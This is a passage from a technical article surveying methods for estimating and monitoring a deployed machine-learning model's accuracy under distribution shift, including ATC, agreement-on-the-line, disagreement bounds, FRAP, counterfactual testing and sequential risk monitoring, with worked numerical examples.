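| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
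| Non-living things, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the test images come from subgroups of each class that were absent from the training data. ATC was still the most accurate method, but its estimates were off by an average of between 11 and 18 points. A team can expect similar errors if its users include a group missing from the training data, such as first-time visitors to a city.

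### Where confidence misleads

Later comparisons found very different errors for ATC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) reported an average error of 2.3 points, while *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported about 14. The second paper included models saved at different stages of training, which may explain the difference. Either way, a team cannot assume that an error published for one set of models applies to its own.

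One source of error in ATC is its single threshold for all classes. If a model's confident errors occur mostly in one class and that class becomes more common, confident errors will outnumber unconfident right answers, and ATC will overestimate accuracy. ALSA learns which regions of the model's raw class scores contain right and wrong answers in the validation data. On two shifts in the mix of Amazon reviews, its average error was about 1 point, compared with almost 6 for ATC and about 4 for plain average confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, however, ATC was more accurate than the same version of ALSA, by 1.9 and 2.7 points.

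A model can also be confident while assigning nearly everything to a few classes. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, therefore compared 12 measures, some of which also reflect how widely the predictions spread over the classes. The most reliable was the nuclear norm of the matrix of predicted probabilities (the sum of its singular values), divided by the largest value that norm can take.

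For four cases and two classes, the measure is 1 if the model is certain of every prediction and assigns two cases to each class. It is 0.71 if the model is certain but assigns all four cases to the same class, even though average confidence is 100% both times. It is 0.5 if the model gives each class a 50% probability for every case.

A team would need labelled examples of several shifts to convert a score of 0.71 into an accuracy estimate, because the score does not mean that the model is 71% accurate. Deng and colleagues tested how closely such measures track accuracy across datasets. The measure also becomes less reliable when the true classes are severely unbalanced. For example, if a bus strike leaves only cars on the road, a good model should predict "car" every time.

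### Agreement between models

When two models give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, so a team can use their disagreement rate to estimate the error rate without labels. But the disagreement rate leaves out cases where both models make the same mistake. In Garg and colleagues' tests on Amazon reviews, the estimate was off by almost 18 percentage points.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a better way to use agreement. As described earlier, the source and target accuracies of many models often lie on a straight line on the probit scale. They showed that the source and target agreement rates between pairs of neural networks often lie on nearly the same line. A team can therefore fit the line to agreement rates, which need no labels, and use it to convert a model's source accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy.

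On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line was

target = 0.870 × source − 0.239.

A source accuracy of 95% is 1.645 on the probit scale, which gives 1.192 for the target, or an accuracy of 88.3%. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.4%, so the estimate for a typical model would be about one point too high. On the datasets where the relation held, the average error of Baek and colleagues' method was at most 2%.

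A poor fit to the agreement rates is also a reason not to rely on the estimate. On six of the eight main datasets, the accuracy and agreement lines each explained at least 97% of the variation. On Camelyon17, which contains tumour images from different hospitals, they explained only 26% for accuracy and 23% for agreement. On wildlife photographs, they explained 74% and 42%, and their slopes differed. For a model with 80% source accuracy, the estimated target accuracy would be 60% from the agreement line and 71% from the accuracy line.

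This warning does not appear under a pure concept shift. The models give the same answers as before, so every pair agrees as often in the target as in the source. The agreement rates therefore form a perfect line, and the estimate equals the old accuracy. The evidence that the agreement and accuracy lines match comes from image datasets with other kinds of shift, and it applies only to neural networks. On the fog images, the agreement lines for random forests and other kinds of model did not match the accuracy line.

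### Worst-case bounds from disagreement

Some teams need a figure that true accuracy is unlikely to fall below. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, refine a method of this kind that Rosenfeld and Garg published in 2023. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. The critic represents a pessimistic guess at what the correct answers might be, given that the model did well on the source. The bound is

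target error ≤ source error + (target disagreement − source disagreement) + sampling allowance.

With n cases each from the source and the target, and a permitted failure rate of δ, the sampling allowance is √(5 ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Suppose the transport model has a source error of 8.5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source trips and 14% of target trips. With 10,000 trips from each and δ = 1%, the allowance is 3.4 points. The target error is then at most 8.5 + 12 + 3.4 = 23.9%, so accuracy is at least 76.1%.

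The bound assumes that the true answers do not disagree with the model more than the critic does. It also assumes that the same rule gives the correct answer in training and deployment, which excludes concept shift. If only the answers change, the inputs are identical in both settings, so the critic cannot disagree with the model more in one than in the other.

Mishra and Liu noticed that where source and target inputs overlap, the critic is trained to both agree and disagree with the model, which often makes it more pessimistic than necessary. Their method, ODD (overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy), trains a domain classifier to identify target inputs that look like source inputs and gives little weight to disagreement on them. This adds the assumption that the model makes no more errors on such inputs in the target than in the source.

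The table shows results for models trained without a technique for making source and target data look alike. The critics used the models' raw class scores.

| Method | Average error (points) | Estimates no higher than true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 | 29% |
| Original critic | 15.3 | 99% |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93% |

ATC gave the most accurate estimates but overestimated accuracy 71% of the time. ODD was more precise than the original critic but failed more often. Its bounds failed in about 7% of tests, although δ was 1%, so its assumptions probably did not hold in some of those tests. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overestimated the overlap between source and target.

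*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement to raise an alarm instead of estimating accuracy. Its method, D3M, gives the model a final layer that produces a distribution of possible class scores for each input. Sampling from this distribution gives many sets of predictions, all plausible given the training data.

The team takes many held-out batches of source inputs. For each batch, it finds the alternative set that disagrees most with the model's usual predictions and records its disagreement rate. Suppose 95% of these rates are below 14%. If the highest rate on a batch of the same size from real use is 19%, the monitor raises an alarm.

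If nothing has shifted, each check has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Under further assumptions about the shift and the correct answers, Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects shifts that lower accuracy and seldom reacts to shifts that don't. D3M does not need the training data after launch, which helps when privacy rules forbid a hospital from keeping patient records on a device. But the alternative predictions all rely on the same internal features and will rarely disagree when the model is confidently wrong.

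### Borrowing a second, general model

The methods so far depend on models trained for the same task, which may make the same mistakes. FRAP, a method from Li, Zhao and colleagues, adds a general vision-language model, such as CLIP, trained on a very wide range of captioned images. It rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble the deployed model's and averages the two, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image. It then scores how well the deployed model's prediction matches this average and applies a threshold set on validation data, much as ATC does.

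Across 18 test collections, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the next best method, COTT, and about 8.5 for ATC. It was the most accurate method on six collections, four of which consist of natural or artificial shifts in CIFAR images. Without those four, the averages calculated from the published figures are 6.9 points for FRAP, 6.7 for ATC and 5.2 for COTT, so FRAP's overall lead comes entirely from the CIFAR images.

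It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from CLIP's broader knowledge. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.10, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave an error of 10.32.

A second model can in principle detect a concept shift if it has information about the change. A general language model might have this information from recent news of a large employer's move, but CLIP cannot learn of the move from the same trip records as before. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested only image classification and assumed covariate shift.

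### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

A team may know more about a shift than the data alone can show. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the software that prepares a model's inputs. Its main example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. A drop in recorded listening may mean that people are losing interest and more of them will leave. It may also mean that the software failed to match users with their listening records and their behaviour has not changed.

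Leest and colleagues show that when a method assumes the wrong cause of a shift, its estimate of the F1 score can be less accurate than the old score. When they increased the share of less active users, importance weighting had an error of 1 point, against 12 for the old score. When they instead set the listening data of half the users to zero, importance weighting had an error of 16 points, against 9 for the old score. Optimal transport, which assumes that the recorded inputs changed while the outcomes stayed the same, was worse than the old score in the first case, with an error of 41 points, and better in the second, with an error of 5.

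Their remedy is to reproduce both kinds of change in old labelled data. For example, if age is now missing for 60% of users, the team deletes age from 60% of the labelled cases and fills the gaps as the live system does. The team then reweights the cases to match the current mix of users, using only inputs that the fault did not affect, runs the model on the altered cases and scores its predictions.

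Leest and colleagues tested this on data on subscriber losses and taxi-trip durations, adding artificial faults to real changes over time. The table shows the average error of each estimate. The first three rows are in F1 points. The last three are for estimates of the model's mean error, where one unit is roughly 1% of a trip's duration.

| Task and fault | Old score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Both changes reproduced |
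|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Subscribers, outdated values | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Subscribers, changed calculation | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Trips, missing values | 3.8 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 1.2 |
| Trips, outdated values | 1.7 | 1.5 | 13.4 | 1.3 |
| Trips, changed calculation | 13.1 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 1.4 |

The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help. In one simulated week, a failed match affected many users, but repairing it would have barely improved the model. In another, replacing outdated listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

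These results come from favourable conditions, because Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and gave the method the records it needed. Its errors grew as they hid more of the faults. The method was slightly less accurate than reporting the old score when it estimated the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values. It also missed a sharp drop in week 8 of a 12-week simulation of the music service, when the share of users leaving almost doubled. The cause is unknown, but the drop was in the data before Leest and colleagues added any faults.

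### Raising an alarm as labels arrive

The transport team doesn't need these substitutes because it can track its model's error directly. But it has to decide whether a rise in error is large enough to matter and too large to be due to chance. If it checks an ordinary 95% interval every day, it will eventually raise a false alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for this situation. The team first chooses a tolerance ε, the rise in error it is willing to accept. It calculates an upper confidence bound U on the source error from labelled source data. After each new labelled case, it updates a lower bound Lₜ on the running error, which is the average expected error since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when

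Lₜ > U + ε.

The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so if the running error never exceeds the source error by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ. The loss must be bounded, as it is when answers are scored right or wrong, and the cases must be independent. The target distribution may keep changing. Repeated trips by the same people would break independence.

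Suppose the app's source error is 8.5% on 10,000 trips, ε is 5 points, and δ is 5%, split equally between the two bounds. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 9.9% on the source error, so the alarm level is 14.9%. If the observed error after launch is a steady 22%, the lower bound must be within 7.1 points of it to trigger the alarm.

If the team checked only once, at a time fixed in advance, about 360 labelled trips would be enough. To check after every trip, the team could divide the permitted error probability over all future checks, giving check t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)), but it would then need about 1,840 trips. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that accumulate the evidence more efficiently and adapt to the variance of the losses, so their method can raise the alarm sooner.

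The running error reacts slowly to a change that comes late. If the app runs for 100 days with an error of 8.5% and the error then jumps to 22%, the average since launch takes another 59 days to pass 13.5%. One remedy is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any test signals a change. This reacts faster, but false alarms will eventually occur, so the team controls the average time between them instead of the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that one such method has a shorter expected detection delay when the error rises more.

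### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

Labels are often too expensive to collect for every case. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model guess most of them and use a few true labels to correct the guesses. Suppose that at one time step there are N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones. Write ỹ for the guessed label, y for the true one, f for the deployed model and ℓ for the loss. The estimate of the current error is

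R̂ = average of ℓ(f(x), ỹ) over the N unlabelled cases + average of [ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), ỹ)] over the n labelled cases.

The first average may be badly wrong, because the guesses may be wrong. The second measures how far off the first is, using labelled cases, which have both a guess and a true label. If both groups are random samples of current cases, the guesses have the same expected effect on each, so they cancel out and leave the true error, even if the guesses are poor.

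For example, suppose the team behind the phone's bus-or-car model asks users how they travelled on 200 randomly chosen trips. A larger model guesses the vehicle for those trips and for 10,000 others. The phone's model disagrees with the larger model on 15% of the 10,000 trips. On the 200 labelled trips, it disagrees with the larger model on 16% but is wrong on 22%. The correction is the 6-point difference, so the estimated error is 15 + 6 = 21%.

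The guesses make the estimate more precise because the small sample now only has to measure the difference between two error counts. If the counts disagree on 20 of the 200 trips, the 95% interval is about ±4.4 points, compared with ±5.7 using the 200 labels alone. Without the guesses, the team would need about 350 labels for the same precision. Guesses unrelated to the true errors would instead add noise. The full method therefore multiplies both terms that contain guesses by a factor η, and learns from earlier data how far to rely on them:

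η = Cov(true loss, guessed loss) / [(1 + n/N) Var(guessed loss)].

The estimate is unbiased for any η chosen before seeing the current data. In the example, the best η is about 0.76, which narrows the interval slightly further, to ±4.2 points.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues use these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, whose limit on false alarms still holds however inaccurate the guesses are. Their experiments had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each time step.

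| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with guesses and labels | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

On the images, a monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The guesses shortened the delay by 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. Better guesses shortened it more. For the language model, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest. These runs allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a team with a stricter limit would wait longer.

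### Choosing which cases to label

The correction works only if the labelled cases represent current use. If the users who answer the question about their trip are mostly regular commuters, their answers will correct the guesses for commuters but may leave large errors for everyone else, and collecting more answers from the same kind of volunteer would not help.

Random sampling avoids this, but the team can often get a more precise estimate by labelling a larger share of some kinds of case and reweighting the results. Suppose the phone's model is unsure on 20% of trips and right on 60% of those, while it is right on 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 88%, and a random sample of 200 trips would give an interval of about ±4.5 points.

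If the team instead labels 100 unsure and 100 confident trips, the plain average is 77.5%, which is far too low. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88%, and the interval narrows to about ±3.9 points. The team has to know each group's share and label a random sample from each. If it labels only unsure trips, it can't detect when the model starts making confident mistakes.

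The same applies to labelling the cases that a domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, as suggested earlier. Those cases help show what has gone wrong, but the deployed model's average accuracy on them is not its accuracy on all current cases.

### Late labels

In Leest and colleagues' music-streaming example, the model makes a prediction seven days before a subscription expires, and a user counts as lost after 30 days without renewing. The full set of labels is therefore available only 37 days after the predictions are made. Loan defaults can take months to appear, and a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes a payment.

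Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can process labels that arrive late and in batches, but its alarm then applies to the period when the model made the predictions being checked. If the music service needs two weeks of cases to detect a drop, the earliest alarm comes about seven weeks after the drop begins.

Labels that arrive early can also mislead. A renewal is known as soon as it happens, but a loss is not certain until day 37. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users leave, and the model identifies 60 of them but wrongly flags 45 of the 900 who stay. A team that scored only the renewals would report 95% accuracy. Once all the labels are in, accuracy is 91.5%, and the team can see that the model missed 40% of the users who left.

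The safest approach is to group predictions by the date the model made them and wait until every label in a group is due before measuring that group's accuracy. Meanwhile, the team can use a label-free estimate and record it, then compare it with the measured accuracy when the labels arrive. After several months, the team will know how large the estimate's errors usually are for its own model, but not how the estimate will perform under a kind of shift that has not yet occurred.

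### What each method needs, assumes and misses

In the table, "source labels" are correct answers for historical cases, and "target labels" are correct answers for cases from real use. Any method that doesn't use target labels can miss a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same.

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Source labels, target inputs | Only the mix of inputs changed, or only the mix of answers | The other kind of shift, groups absent from the source |
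| ATC | Source labels, the model's confidence on both sides | Confident errors and unconfident right answers stay equally common | New subgroups, changes in class frequencies |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Source labels, several neural networks | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | Errors the networks share |
| Critic and ODD | Source labels, a trained critic | The same rule gives the answers on both sides, and the critic is pessimistic enough | Concept shift, overestimated overlap |
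| D3M | A model with a special final layer, held-out source inputs | Harmful shifts increase disagreement among plausible predictions | Confident errors, and how far accuracy has fallen |
| FRAP | Source labels, a general model that can do the task | Covariate shift, and useful guidance from the general model | Errors both models share, tasks the general model does badly |
| Counterfactual model testing | Source labels, records of how the software prepared the inputs | The team can identify and reproduce the changes | Unrecorded faults, new relations between inputs and outcomes |
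| Sequential monitoring | Source labels, a stream of target labels | Independent cases, labels that represent current use | Rises within the tolerance, and for a long time a sudden drop after a good period |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | Source labels, a few random target labels, many guessed ones | The labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same current distribution | Problems among users who never provide labels, and brief drops |
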